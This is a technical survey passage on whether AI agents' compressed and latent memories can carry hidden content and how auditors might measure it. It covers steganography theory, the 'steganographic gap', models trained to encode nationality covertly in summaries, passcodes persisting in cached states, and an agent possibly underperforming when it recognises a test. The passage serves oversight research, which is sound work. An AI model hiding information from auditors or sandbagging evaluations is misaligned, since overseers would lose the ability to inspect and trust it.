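# Hidden content in the compressed memory of AI agents, and how far an audit can rule it out

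## How agents compress their own memory, and what an auditor can see of it

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a command line and reading the results before choosing its next action. The model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent on a long task has to fit its history into less space. *Resolution as Attention for Efficient Agent Memory Perception* (2026) names retrieval and compression as the main approaches. With retrieval, the agent keeps its full record in outside storage and looks up pieces of it. With compression, the agent continues from a shorter record, called a compressed memory, that replaces the original. Some compressed memories are ordinary prose, but others, called latent memory, consist of vectors or cached internal states that nobody can read as text. An agent might use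 latent memory to carry forward information that an inspection would miss.

### Tokens, attention and the cache

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can process at once. The model converts each token into an embedding, a vector of typically several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a series of layers that each update them. The intermediate numbers are called activations.

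Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens. The layer computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of token $i$ with the key of every token $j$ up to and including $i$, and converts the results into weights $a_{ij}$ that sum to one and are proportional to $\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})$, where $d$ is the dimension of the key. The output for token $i$ is the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$. Later tokens never alter the keys and values of earlier ones, so the model can compute them once and store them in what is called the KV cache. The cache holds more than a copy of the text, because above the first layer a token's key and value also depend on the tokens before it, and the same word therefore leaves different entries after different texts.

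The cache also takes up a lot of memory. Deng, Zhang and colleagues point out in *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?* (2024) that it grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the computation for attention grows with the square of that length. For a small model such as Llama3-8B, the cache for 128,000 tokens can take up as much memory as the model itself.

### One cycle of compression

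An agent repairing a fault in a large program opens a file, runs a test or searches the code at each step, and the output is added to its context. *On Problems of Implicit Context Compression for Software Engineering Agents* (Gelvan, Slinko and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of more than a million tokens per issue of this kind. Most of the context tends to come from tools. In the web-search agents examined in *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), tool outputs made up 96.7% of the context by the fourth step. Developers have reasons to compress the context well before it reaches the hard limit. According to xAI's *Context Compaction*, each follow-up request to a hosted model resends the earlier messages, and the developer pays for them again. Response quality also falls as a conversation grows, according to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*.

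Anthropic's interface for its Claude models provides a complete example of this process, which Anthropic calls compaction. According to Anthropic's *Compaction*, the agent works until its context passes a threshold, 150,000 tokens by default. The server then prompts Claude to summarise the transcript. The default prompt includes a warning that the raw history may not be accessible later and a request for anything that would help, including the state of the task and the next steps. The server stores the summary in a compaction block and drops what came before the block, and Claude continues from there. In Anthropic's sample figures, Claude reads 180,000 tokens and writes 3,500, a reduction of about fifty to one.

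When the context fills up again, the agent summarizes a conversation that already begins with a summary. After several rounds, its memory can contain statements whose original source left the context three or four compressions ago.

The writer is the model that produces the memory, and the reader is the model that later works from it. Often the same model does both, but they can be different. xAI suggests that customers who compact frequently use a smaller or faster model to do it. In the system Liu and colleagues built, a separate compressor condenses the tool outputs, while the agent still reads its instructions and its own earlier reasoning and tool calls as ordinary text.

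### Three forms of memory

Some forms of compressed memory let a person read more of what the model receives than others do. The most legible form is a text summary that the model processes from scratch. Anthropic's compaction appears to work this way, because it returns the summary as plain text and Anthropic says the summary enters the prompt cache as new content, which implies that the model computes fresh keys and values for it. An ordinary model can write such a summary on request without special training, but some researchers train the skill anyway. *MEMENTO* (Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) lists several systems trained to do this for long mathematical reasoning, including InftyThink, which learns from worked examples, and its successor InftyThink+, which adds reinforcement learning.

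Here an auditor can read the same words as the reader, but the block may also hold something besides those words. *Messages*, Anthropic's reference page for the interface, lists a second field in the compaction block, next to the summary. Anthropic labels this field "opaque metadata from prior compaction", and the customer must send it back unchanged.

A text summary can also keep its cached states. The model writes the summary while the original text is still in context, and the system then deletes the original's entries from the KV cache but keeps the summary's. A person looking at the memory sees a normal summary, but the model reading it attends to keys and values it computed with the full original in view, and those can hold information that the words leave out. In MEMENTO, a current example, Kontonis and colleagues train the model first with the full text visible and then with each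 stretch of reasoning masked once its summary is complete.

The least legible form has no words at all. A soft prompt is a series of learned vectors that go into the model's input at the point where word embeddings would normally go. *ElasticMem* (2026) gives the input as

$$X = [E(x_1), \dots, E(x_T), z_1, \dots, z_B],$$

where $E(x_t)$ is the embedding of an ordinary token and each $z$ is a vector of the same length that need not match any entry in the vocabulary. When such a vector stands for a longer stretch of text it is a memory token, or gist token. Deng and colleagues describe how a model can produce them as it reads: it takes the text in segments of $L$ tokens, condenses each segment into $t$ gist tokens, and so compresses by a factor of $L/t$. A factor of four saves 75% of the memory. The system can store the final activations of the gist tokens and feed them back in as inputs,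 or it can keep their keys and values in the cache.

The in-context autoencoder, a common way to train memory tokens, uses two copies of one model. The encoder turns a long text into a few memory tokens, and the decoder receives those tokens in place of the text. Training changes only the encoder, first so that the decoder can reproduce or continue the original text, and then so that the decoder does well at the task the memory is meant for. Gelvan and colleagues tried this on a coding agent with the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, compressing long tool outputs and leaving the agent's own actions as text. The agent could take about 40% more steps, but it solved only 7 of 500 software problems, against 19 for the plain model and 86 for a model the team fine-tuned without compression. The team suspects that small errors, such as a slightly wrong file path, compound over many steps,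 and that training did not reward the encoder for keeping information needed beyond the next step.

More recent systems do better. Coca-Cola, the compressor that Liu and colleagues published in November 2026, turns each tool output into a fixed number of latent tokens, and its training makes no attempt to recover the text. The team runs the agent once on the full output and once on the compressed version, which gives two probability distributions over the agent's next action, $p_{\text{full}}$ and $p_{\text{latent}}$. They then adjust the compressor to minimise

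$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{KL}}\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{full}} \,\|\, p_{\text{latent}}) + \lambda_{\text{CE}}\, \text{CE}(y, p_{\text{latent}}).$$

The first term measures how far the two distributions differ, the second penalises departures from the action $y$ in a recorded run, and the two $\lambda$ factors set their relative weight. On four sets of web-search questions, this method cut the agent's token use by 70% to 89% and made its answers more accurate. The objective is awkward for an auditor because it rewards the compressor only for producing vectors that lead to the same next action, not for producing vectors that translate back into the original text.

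*Memorilla* (2026) applies latent memory to an agent's whole experience. The system adds each turn of a text adventure game to a store of vectors, then draws a few soft memory tokens from it at the next turn. The agent finished 37.5% of unfamiliar games in at least one of three attempts, compared with 25.0% for the same agent with its full history in context.

Liu and colleagues also estimate how much information a vector can hold. A text of $n$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $|\mathcal{V}|$ can carry at most $n \log_2 |\mathcal{V}|$ bits, or about 17 bits per token if the vocabulary has 150,000 entries. For $m$ vectors with $d_{\text{eff}}$ usable coordinates, each of which can take $B$ distinguishable values, the limit is $m\, d_{\text{eff}} \log_2 B$. For illustration, one vector with a thousand usable coordinates and four values for each could carry 2,000 bits. How much a memory carries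 in practice depends on what the compressor can encode and what the agent can use, but the limit for vectors is high enough that a memory token could hold a good deal besides its summary of the text.

### Compaction in deployed products

Commercial interfaces already give customers memories they cannot read. OpenAI lets developers set a token threshold. When a conversation crosses it, the server runs a compaction pass, returns an encrypted compaction item, prunes the old context and continues. OpenAI says the item carries forward "key prior state and reasoning" and is "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". Automatic compaction also saves in the item the declarations of any tools the developer added during the conversation. Some of the earlier conversation may remain readable alongside the item. In a sample response from OpenAI, a user's request for a landing page for a dog-petting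 café appears in plain text next to a compaction item containing only an encrypted string.

xAI's interface, in its September 2026 version, replaces the entire conversation with one encrypted item, which has meaning only when the customer sends it back to xAI. The customer does see some figures. In xAI's sample, 45 messages with a total of 12,000 tokens shrink to a record that took 800 tokens to generate, 240 of them spent on reasoning.

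An auditor can learn little about what kind of memory an agent has from the fact that it is encrypted. Encryption hides content from everyone without the key, and the provider can undo it. For example, Claude's reasoning is held in encrypted "thinking blocks". Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that nobody can see their content by inspecting a transcript, but that some users had been able to get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning by editing the conversation before a block. Claude could print it because the encrypted content was readable text. If a provider encrypted memory tokens instead, decryption would yield a list of numbers, which the provider's own staff could read no better than the customer could.

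OpenAI's wording could describe either text or memory tokens. Elsewhere in the same guide, OpenAI calls the output a "summary", and xAI measures its record in tokens. That would be natural for text, but memory tokens can be counted the same way, and neither company specifies the format. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's tool for testing AI systems, supports models from both companies and from Anthropic. *Compaction*, Inspect's guide to this feature, says that OpenAI's and Anthropic's built-in compaction both produce a "provider-specific representation", although Anthropic's summaries are plain text.

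An on-screen summary does not prove what the agent retained either. The Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to the programs people use them through, has an optional field for a displayable summary. Under the specification, this summary should "faithfully represent" what the agent retained while omitting internal instructions, but readers have to trust that the agent's developer complied.

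### What an auditor has to work with

An auditor wants to know whether the agent reading a compressed memory can use information in it that the audit would miss. How well the auditor can answer depends on access to four things, and few auditors have them all: the model's weights, the decrypted memory, the source context that was compressed, and the running agent, which lets the auditor repeat a step under changed conditions.

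| Auditor | Weights | Memory | Source context | Rerunning the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer of OpenAI or xAI | No | Encrypted | Yes, if the customer kept the transcript | Yes, but without editing inside the memory |
| Customer of Anthropic | No | Summary text and an opaque field | Yes, if the customer kept the transcript | Yes, including with a summary of the customer's own |
| The provider | Yes | Yes, after decryption | Only if it stored the conversation | Yes |
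| Researcher with an open-weight agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The source context is often easier to obtain than the rest. Compaction in Inspect changes only the model's input, and the tool keeps the complete message history, so an evaluator can compare each memory with the text it was made from. A customer who has kept a transcript can also run the agent's next step twice, once from the compacted item and once from the transcript, if it still fits in the context window. A difference between the runs would show that compression changed the agent's behaviour, but would not reveal what the memory contained.

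Providers have better access to everything an audit needs except, in some cases, the record itself. Under a zero-data-retention agreement, Anthropic does not store data sent through its compaction feature after returning the response, and OpenAI designed its compaction to work under similar terms. If a customer uses such terms with an encrypted memory, the customer holds the transcript and the encrypted item while the provider holds the model weights and the decryption key, so a full audit would need both to cooperate.

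## What it means for a memory to contain hidden content

Even with full access to a memory, an auditor needs a definition of hidden content that an experiment can confirm or refute. An obvious candidate is Shannon's mutual information, $I(Y;Z)$, the number of bits by which a signal $Z$ reduces uncertainty about a fact $Y$. It ignores how hard the fact is to extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages. An encrypted message has high mutual information with an opponent's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but an analyst without the key learns almost nothing from it. A readable memory and an encrypted copy would get the same score, so mutual information cannot identify content that an auditor would miss.

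### Whether internal states keep the whole text

Language models make this problem worse, because their activations may retain everything they have read. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that a standard transformer almost surely gives different prompts different final states (the last layer's activation at the last token). They treat the distance between two prompts' final states as a function of the model's weights. This function is so smooth that it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. It can't be zero everywhere, because some choice of weights always separates the two prompts. Randomly initialised weights therefore give the prompts different final states with probability one, and gradient descent preserves this. They also compared about five billion pairs of real prompts and found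 no pair with the same final state.

The theorem does not directly cover compressed memory, because it concerns a string of ordinary tokens and the state at the last of them. It does not apply to text summaries, because two different histories can produce the same summary, and a model that reads only the summary cannot distinguish them. Memory tokens are closer to the theorem's setting. If the compressor is a standard transformer and the memory token is one more entry in its vocabulary, the source text followed by that token is a prompt, and the same argument should apply to the state at that token. Systems that mask part of the text, or that feed earlier memory vectors back in as input, would need a separate proof.

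The theorem also assumes numbers of unlimited precision. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has 65,536 bits. At 17 bits per token, that is enough to distinguish arbitrary texts only if they are shorter than about 4,000 tokens. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a modest number at 4 bits. The worst-case separation between states also shrank as the context grew.

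Where different texts produce different states, each state has only one possible source text. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) argues that the difficulty is computing that text efficiently. Nikolaou and colleagues have an algorithm that recovers a prompt exactly by trying candidate tokens one position at a time. It took about 28 seconds on average for 20-token prompts in GPT-2 Small, a small early language model. But the algorithm needs the state at every position, and compression discards most of those states. They leave efficient recovery from the final vector alone to future work. A memory could therefore have only one possible source text even if neither the auditor nor the agent could recover most of it.

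### Usable information

Xu and colleagues replace the all-powerful observer of Shannon's theory with a limited one. They begin with a class $\mathcal{V}$ of decoders, such as all linear classifiers or all neural networks of a certain size. Each decoder $f$ takes the signal and returns a probability for every possible value of $Y$. The predictive $\mathcal{V}$-entropy is the lowest average loss that any decoder in the class can achieve:

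$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[Z](Y)\big].$$

The corresponding quantity without the signal is $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing)$. Usable information, which the paper calls predictive $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the drop from one to the other:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z).$$

The class of decoders must include ones that ignore the signal, so usable information is never negative. If the class contains every possible decoder, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information.

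For example, suppose two coordinates of a memory vector, each either 1 or −1, record whether a user changed a password. Equal signs mean yes, opposite signs mean no, and all four combinations are equally common. A linear classifier achieves its lowest average loss by ignoring the coordinates and giving each answer a probability of one half, so for linear classifiers the memory has zero bits of usable information about whether the password changed. A small neural network can read the answer perfectly, so for it the memory has one bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) states more generally that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low usable information.

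Computation can also increase usable information, though it cannot increase information by Shannon's measure. If someone multiplies the two coordinates, the sign of the product gives the answer, and a linear classifier can then extract the full bit. Decrypting an intercepted message also increases the information a reader can use. Compression is a computation too, and an agent's memory may contain a conclusion that the writer worked out from thousands of lines of test output. That conclusion derives entirely from the source text, but the reader may get more usable information from it than from the text. An auditor who knows the whole source text therefore cannot assume that the memory adds no usable information.

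The auditor's main interest is in what the memory adds to its declared content. *Conditional probing* (2021) provides a suitable measure. With $M$ for the memory and $D$ for the declared content, it is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(M \to Y \mid D) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid D) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid D, M).$$

In practice, the auditor trains one decoder on the declared content with zeros in place of the memory, trains another on the declared content and the actual memory, and compares their losses. Both decoders have the declared content, so the memory can't lower the loss just by repeating it. A simpler comparison, between a decoder given only the memory and one given only the summary, can miss information that the memory adds to the summary. If the summary reveals a fact in half of all cases and the memory reveals it in the other half, the two decoders score the same, although a decoder given both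 would recover the fact every time.

A memory has undeclared content about $Y$ if this quantity is positive for the decoders available to the agent that reads it. The content is hidden if the auditor's decoders cannot extract it.

### The classical definition of steganography

Hidden content has a much older theory in steganography, the practice of concealing that a message exists at all. Cryptography, by contrast, protects only the content of a message, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) explains. In the standard illustration, two prisoners plan an escape in letters that a warden reads. The cryptographer Christian Cachin gave the problem its first information-theoretic definition in 1998. Let $P_0$ be the distribution of innocent letters and $P_1$ the distribution of letters with a hidden message. The scheme is $\varepsilon$-secure if

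$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_1 \,\|\, P_0) \le \varepsilon,$$

and perfectly secure if the two distributions are identical. A computational version from 2002 requires only that no efficient test can tell them apart by more than a negligible margin.

*Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) describes a method that achieves perfect security. The sender starts with an innocent letter, lists all the letters that were equally likely, and sends the one whose position in the list encodes the secret. The warden sees each letter as often as if nothing were hidden, so no statistical test of the letters can detect a secret.

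Both definitions require a reference distribution $P_0$, and nobody has one for the memories of AI agents. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, point out that collecting examples of written reasoning without hidden content is circular, because it requires already being able to recognise hidden content. For latent memory, even a single such example is hard to obtain, since nobody can read a vector and confirm that it contains nothing hidden.

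*Beyond the Transcript* (2026) nevertheless attempts something similar for latent messages between agents. Its method learns what neutral exchanges look like, then flags messages that are both unusual and harmful in their effect. The same kind of detector, applied to memory, would miss any undeclared content that the architecture puts into every memory, because it would have learned that content as normal.

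### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues need no reference distribution because they look at what readers can do with a signal. Their Receiver can decode any hidden content, while their Sentinel is a trusted reader of comparable ability that does not know the encoding. The auditor gives both an auditing task consisting of a context $X$, a correct answer $Y$ and a scoring rule $u$, such as accuracy. The team uses a score instead of the logarithmic loss above because probabilities from different language models are hard to compare.

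Let $U_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ be the best expected score that readers in a class $\mathcal{V}$ can achieve from the context alone, and $U_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X, Z)$ the best they can achieve with the signal as well. The signal's value to those readers is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y \mid X) = U_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X, Z) - U_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

The steganographic gap is the Receiver's gain minus the Sentinel's, and the normalised gap expresses it as a fraction of the Receiver's gain:

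$$\Delta = I_{\text{rec}} - I_{\text{sen}}, \qquad \tilde{\Delta} = \frac{\Delta}{I_{\text{rec}}} = 1 - \frac{I_{\text{sen}}}{I_{\text{rec}}}.$$

Suppose an agent completes 40% of its tasks without its memory and 70% with it. A comparison reader also completes 40% without the memory but only 55% with it. The gains are 30 and 15 points, so the gap is 15 points and the normalised gap is 0.5, meaning the comparison reader gets half the benefit that the agent gets from the memory. The table below compares this case with two variations.

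| Comparison reader | Agent, without and with memory | Comparison reader, without and with memory | Gap | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads part of the memory | 40%, 70% | 40%, 55% | 15 points | 0.5 |
| Starts from a lower score | 40%, 70% | 25%, 55% | 0 points | 0 |
| Cannot read the memory at all | 40%, 70% | 40%, 40% | 30 points | 1 |

The middle row has the same final scores as the first but no gap, because the measure compares gains. A weak comparison reader can produce a negative gap. Anwar and colleagues found one when they used a 3-billion-parameter model as the Sentinel for a 14-billion-parameter model, because the smaller model had more to gain from lightly encoded reasoning.

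The team also tested whether the gap grows when the Sentinel has learned less of the code. They trained versions of a small model to track a series of coin flips while writing code words, such as "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. For the version with the largest codebook, the normalised gap was 0.92 against a Sentinel that had learned no code words, and 0.29 against one that had learned half of them. When the same model played both roles, the gap was about zero. These experiments all used written reasoning, so they support the measure but don't test it on latent memory.

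Cachin's definition is a special case of this framework, in which the auditing task is to decide whether a message contains anything hidden, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and the Sentinel can use any statistical test. The normalised gap is then $1 - \text{TV}(P_0, P_1)$, where TV is the total variation distance, which measures how far two distributions differ on a scale from 0 to 1. A perfectly secure scheme has a normalised gap of 1.

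### Applying the gap to an agent's memory

A compressed memory is a message from a model to itself. Anwar and colleagues treat a model's written reasoning the same way, with one model as both sender and Receiver. For a memory, the Receiver is the agent that normally reads it. The auditor can include the declared content in the context $X$ for both readers, so that the gap measures only what the memory adds to that content.

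The method requires that the auditor can intercept the signal and replay it to both readers, and that the decisions can be carried out safely in a test environment. A researcher with an open-weight agent can meet these conditions, while a customer with an encrypted compaction item can measure the agent's gain but cannot give the item to a Sentinel.

The test can detect hidden content only if the content also affects behaviour during the test. This is more likely with written reasoning, which usually leads straight to an answer, than with a memory, which is kept for later use. For example, an instruction that matters only when the agent reaches a certain file, perhaps hundreds of steps later, will not affect the next ten steps.

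Finding a Sentinel is even harder. Most capable language models can read another model's English, but only the agent has learned to read its memory tokens. An unrelated model may not use vectors of the same length, and even if it does, the coordinates will have different meanings. Such a model would gain nothing from any memory, so the normalised gap would always be 1, as in the last row of the table. Experience with similar vectors may not help much either. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026), the latent channels depended on adapters trained for a specific task, and initial attempts to reuse them on different tasks brought no detectable benefit.

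The auditor could train a Sentinel, starting from a copy of the agent's model as it was before it learned to use memory tokens. If the copy learns only to reproduce the source text from the vectors, the gap will measure whatever helps the agent but does not help with reproduction. With too little training, the copy cannot read even the declared content, and the gap is too large. If the copy trains on the agent's own tasks, it may also learn to use the hidden content, which closes the gap even though the auditor still does not know what that content is.

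Alternatively, the auditor can keep the agent's own weights and change the input, giving the agent its memory in one run and the best text the auditor can produce from that memory in the other. Kontonis and colleagues made a similar comparison in MEMENTO, whose summaries keep cached states computed while the full reasoning was in view. They kept the text of the summaries the same but recomputed the states without the original reasoning. Accuracy on 30 competition mathematics problems fell from 66.1% to 50.8%. The difference must come from the cached states, though some of it may reflect the model's lack of practice with recomputed ones.

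This kind of comparison matches the two readers' abilities well, but it drops the requirement that the Sentinel be trusted. An agent that recognised the test could deliberately do worse when it had its memory, which would shrink the gap.

### Why a weak Sentinel produces a gap

A gap is evidence of a private encoding only if the two readers are equally good at everything else. Anwar and colleagues call this assumption matched public capability. Let $Z_0$ be the openly readable part of the signal and $A$ any other information unrelated to the secret and its key. The assumption is that

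$$U_{\text{rec}}(Y \mid X, Z_0, A) = U_{\text{sen}}(Y \mid X, Z_0, A).$$

They show what happens without it in an example where nothing is concealed. Let $Y$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the signal be $Z = Y + \eta$, where $\eta$ is normally distributed noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The Receiver guesses 1 whenever $Z$ exceeds one half, and is right about 69% of the time. The Sentinel is too simple to learn a threshold and always guesses 1, which is right 50% of the time. The gap is 19 percentage points, and because the Sentinel gained nothing from the signal, the normalised gap is 1, the same as for a perfectly secure secret code.

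The team encountered a milder version of this in practice. They trained a model to mark loan summaries with upper-case or lower-case headings, depending on the applicant's nationality, and to decode the marking when it made the loan decision. The unfamiliar style of these summaries lowered the Sentinel's accuracy to 47.8%, compared with 68.2% on ordinary ones. When the Sentinel first rewrote each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose to 65.2%, and the gap fell from 52 points to about 35.

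Anwar and colleagues regard a false alarm of this kind as a sign that the auditor has chosen an unsuitable Sentinel. They recommend trying several Sentinels of different ability, since a gap that persists against strong ones is better evidence of steganography. For latent memory, a Sentinel has to be good at reading one particular model's vectors, and a generally stronger model may not be better at this. Even with text, when the Receiver was a version of GPT-4.1 that the team had trained to write in cipher, Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 had smaller gaps than those based on the newer GPT-5. The team suggests that models from the same family may share habits that help with decoding, or that the newer models' stricter guardrails may have hindered them.

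A gap caused by a weak Sentinel still matters to an auditor whose own tools are no better. The agent can use something in its memory that the auditor cannot see, even if nobody put it there on purpose.

### What kind of hidden content it is

Suppose an auditor has the stored vectors and their source text but cannot run the agent. Using trained decoders, the auditor may find that the vectors contain a particular fact beyond the declared content. Several questions would remain about what kind of content it is, even though a decoder can extract it.

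**Concealed or merely unread.** Content is concealed if it takes its form because that form evades inspection. It is merely unread if the writer would have stored it the same way with no auditor around, and the auditor has not yet applied the right decoder. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise a loan application and then decide from the summary alone, which is close to how an agent uses a text memory. The training penalised any mention of nationality and rewarded the model for conveying it through a positive or negative tone. A search for nationalities would have found nothing in these summaries. But a model without this training predicted the decision from them as accurately as the trained one, at about 88%, so the gap between the two was not positive. A better reader can expose such content. If a better reader finds nothing, the content may be concealed or the reader may still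 lack the skill to decode it, and an auditor cannot tell which from the vectors alone.

Hidden content can be deliberate, meaning that the model stored it for a purpose of its own, or a by-product of the architecture or the training objective. The extra information in MEMENTO's cached states is a by-product of how the system computes them. Even concealed content need not be deliberate, because training that penalises readable content can push a model towards unreadable forms without the model planning it. A positive gap cannot distinguish deliberate content from by-products, as Anwar and colleagues acknowledge. The evidence has to come from the model that wrote the memory, for instance from its training history or from whether it stores different things when its incentives change.

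Hidden content is **consequential** if it improves the reader's performance on some task and **inert** if it does not. A watermark that identifies the company behind a model is inert for almost any task an agent performs. A classical detector could flag it, but the steganographic gap would be zero however many bits the watermark contained. A single hidden bit that determines the agent's next action could produce a large gap. To tell the two kinds apart, an auditor has to run the agent, for example with one memory swapped for another and everything else fixed. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) makes this kind of swap with messages between agents.

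The gap also depends on the task. In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues encoded the words of a model's reasoning with a letter-substitution cipher but left the numbers readable. The gap was close to zero when the task was to answer the original question, which the Sentinel could do from the numbers. It rose sharply when the task was to tell whether the reasoning mentioned being evaluated. Anwar and colleagues also prove that for any finite set of auditing tasks, some hidden content leaves the gap at zero on all of them.

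## How undeclared content gets into a memory

A memory can hold undeclared content only if it has more room than its declared content needs, and latent memory has a great deal of spare room. Some undeclared content gets in as a side effect of how a transformer computes its cached states, and some gets in because memories are trained only for their effect on later tasks. A model might also put content there on purpose.

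### How much a vector can hold

*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a vector of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each has 32,768 bits, enough to spell out about 1,931 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256. The summaries that Kontonis and colleagues used to train MEMENTO average 194 tokens. The text of a summary that long can carry at most about 3,300 bits, and in practice much less, because a language model can predict a good part of any ordinary sentence. In Qwen3-8B, each token also leaves 144 kilobytes of cached keys and values, so a 194-token summary leaves about 229 million bits, roughly 70,000 times the limit for its text.

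No model can use all of those bits. To measure how much text a model can recover from one vector, Kuratov and colleagues froze the model's weights, placed an input vector in front of a chosen text, and adjusted the vector by gradient descent until the model predicted at least 99% of the tokens correctly. They optimized a separate vector for each text. Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens from a single vector. The smaller Llama-3.2-1B, whose vectors have 2,048 numbers, reproduced 512 tokens from one vector and 7,168 from sixteen.

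Part of each text comes from the model's own knowledge of language, so the team also tested random sequences of words. The limits fell to 792 tokens for the larger model and 316 for the smaller one, but the vector's contribution hardly changed. In the smaller model, the vector reduced the uncertainty about a text by about 2,120 bits for passages from books and 2,265 bits for random words, or about 7% of its 32,768 bits. A single vector could therefore hold about twenty random 16-character passwords, which take about 105 bits each.

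The 99% threshold is misleading. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, point out that the test supplies the correct preceding tokens at every step, and that the remaining errors cluster at the first two tokens. When the model has to generate the text by itself, an early mistake disrupts everything after it. In one set of tests, vectors that scored about 99% with the correct tokens supplied reproduced less than 1% of the text without them. The team therefore built up each vector one token at a time, adding a token only when the model could reproduce the text so far without error. Llama-3.1-8B still reached 1,438 tokens on average.

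These vectors were not useful even when the model could recite the text from them perfectly. Tarasov and colleagues put the finished vector in front of the original text and gave Llama-3.1-8B a multiple-choice test of which continuation fits best. Accuracy fell from 61.9% to about 41%, although the full text was still available to the model. On exam questions that required the model to generate an answer, it produced no valid answers, while a random vector did little harm. When the team blocked attention to the vector in the first several layers, the model regained its normal accuracy but could no longer recite the text. The vector seems to push the model into reciting rather than give it information to reason with.

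In the same work, searches that started from the same point but used different learning rates ended in vectors that were far apart and nearly at right angles, yet worked equally well. If many different vectors can stand for the same text, the choice among them could in principle carry a further message, much as the choice among equally likely letters does in classical steganography. The amount of text a vector can hold also depends on the model reading it. A vector could make Qwen3-8B recite 119 tokens when the team cut the model down to its first layer, 625 with eight layers, and 774 with all 36. An auditor using a smaller model than the agent's may therefore recover less from a vector than the agent can.

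The vectors in the cramming experiments come from a long search for each text, which no agent performs when it compresses its memory. Kuratov and colleagues report that trained compressors recover text exactly only at ratios up to about ten to one. The cramming experiments show how much a memory could contain, but not whether real memories contain anything undeclared.

### Traces in cached states

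The clearest evidence that undeclared content gets into a memory comes from MEMENTO, in which a model reasons in blocks that average about 1,150 tokens and writes a summary after each one. The system then deletes the block but keeps the summary's cached states, which the model computed while the full reasoning was still in context.

When Kontonis and colleagues recomputed those states from the visible summaries alone, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition fell by about 15 points. The original score averages 64 attempts at each problem and the recomputed one only 8, but the sampling error is about three points, too small to explain the drop. The result does not show what the original states contained.

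A second experiment shows that a summary's cached states can contain facts unrelated to its text. The team took the model's written reasoning on competition problems and inserted a random five-digit passcode into one block. They left the summaries unchanged, so the wording revealed nothing about the passcode. The model then processed the edited text, with finished blocks deleted as usual, and the team trained a probe, here a small neural network, to predict each digit from the cached states of a single summary. No passcode appeared in both the training and the test data, so the probe could not succeed by memorising passcodes. Random guessing would get 10% of the digits right.

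The team compared the probe's results on three summaries. The direct condition used the model's summary of the block containing the passcode, written with that block in view. The masked condition used the next summary, written after the system had deleted the block. The control was the summary written before the block appeared, so it could not contain any trace of the passcode.

| Condition | Summary that the probe read | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
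|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The one before the passcode's block | 10% | 10% |
| Direct | The one for the passcode's block | 65.2% | 71.2% |
| Masked | The one after it | 26.7% | 23.0% |

In the direct condition, the probe recovered roughly 60–70% of the digits. The masked result is more surprising, because the model computed the states in that condition without access to the passcode. The signal must have passed through the states of the earlier summary, which were still in the cache. An agent's memory could therefore retain traces of material that left the context more than one compression ago.

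Deeper layers held more of the signal. In the masked condition, the fourth layer of Qwen3-8B gave 10.8%, hardly better than guessing, while the last layer gave 26.5%. For Qwen3-32B the figures were 12.8% and 22.4%. The direct condition showed the same pattern more weakly, rising from 51.6% at the fourth layer of the smaller model to 64.9% at the last. This fits how transformers work, since attention moves information between tokens once per layer and later layers can build on the result. An auditor who examined only the early layers would have found almost no hidden content in the masked summaries.

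Kontonis and colleagues argue that the channel comes from the structure of the transformer, not from anything the model learned. They trained a four-layer toy transformer on artificial sequences of digits and running totals. Its masked summaries leaked digits at a similar rate, about 26% at the last layer. The rate fell to 21% one summary later and was still 1.3 times chance seven blocks away. As training raised the model's accuracy at its task from 77% to 95%, the leakage stayed between 17% and 19%. It should have grown if the model had been learning to use the channel.

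The argument is persuasive but not conclusive. A model with 77% accuracy has already learned a good deal, so a network with random weights would have been a cleaner comparison. The running totals also depend on the digits, so they may explain part of the weak signal at long distances. But the basic mechanism hardly needs experimental support, because deleting a token's cache entries does not change the states already computed from them at other tokens.

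### Whether the model uses the traces

A probe can succeed even if the model itself cannot use the passcode. The best evidence that a model can use it comes from *Thinking Outside the Box* (DeLise and Cromelin, 2026), which tested five ordinary models without training them for the task. DeLise and Cromelin kept only the 512 most recent entries in the KV cache and asked each model for a secret code whose own entry had already been removed. The model chose among four answers, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

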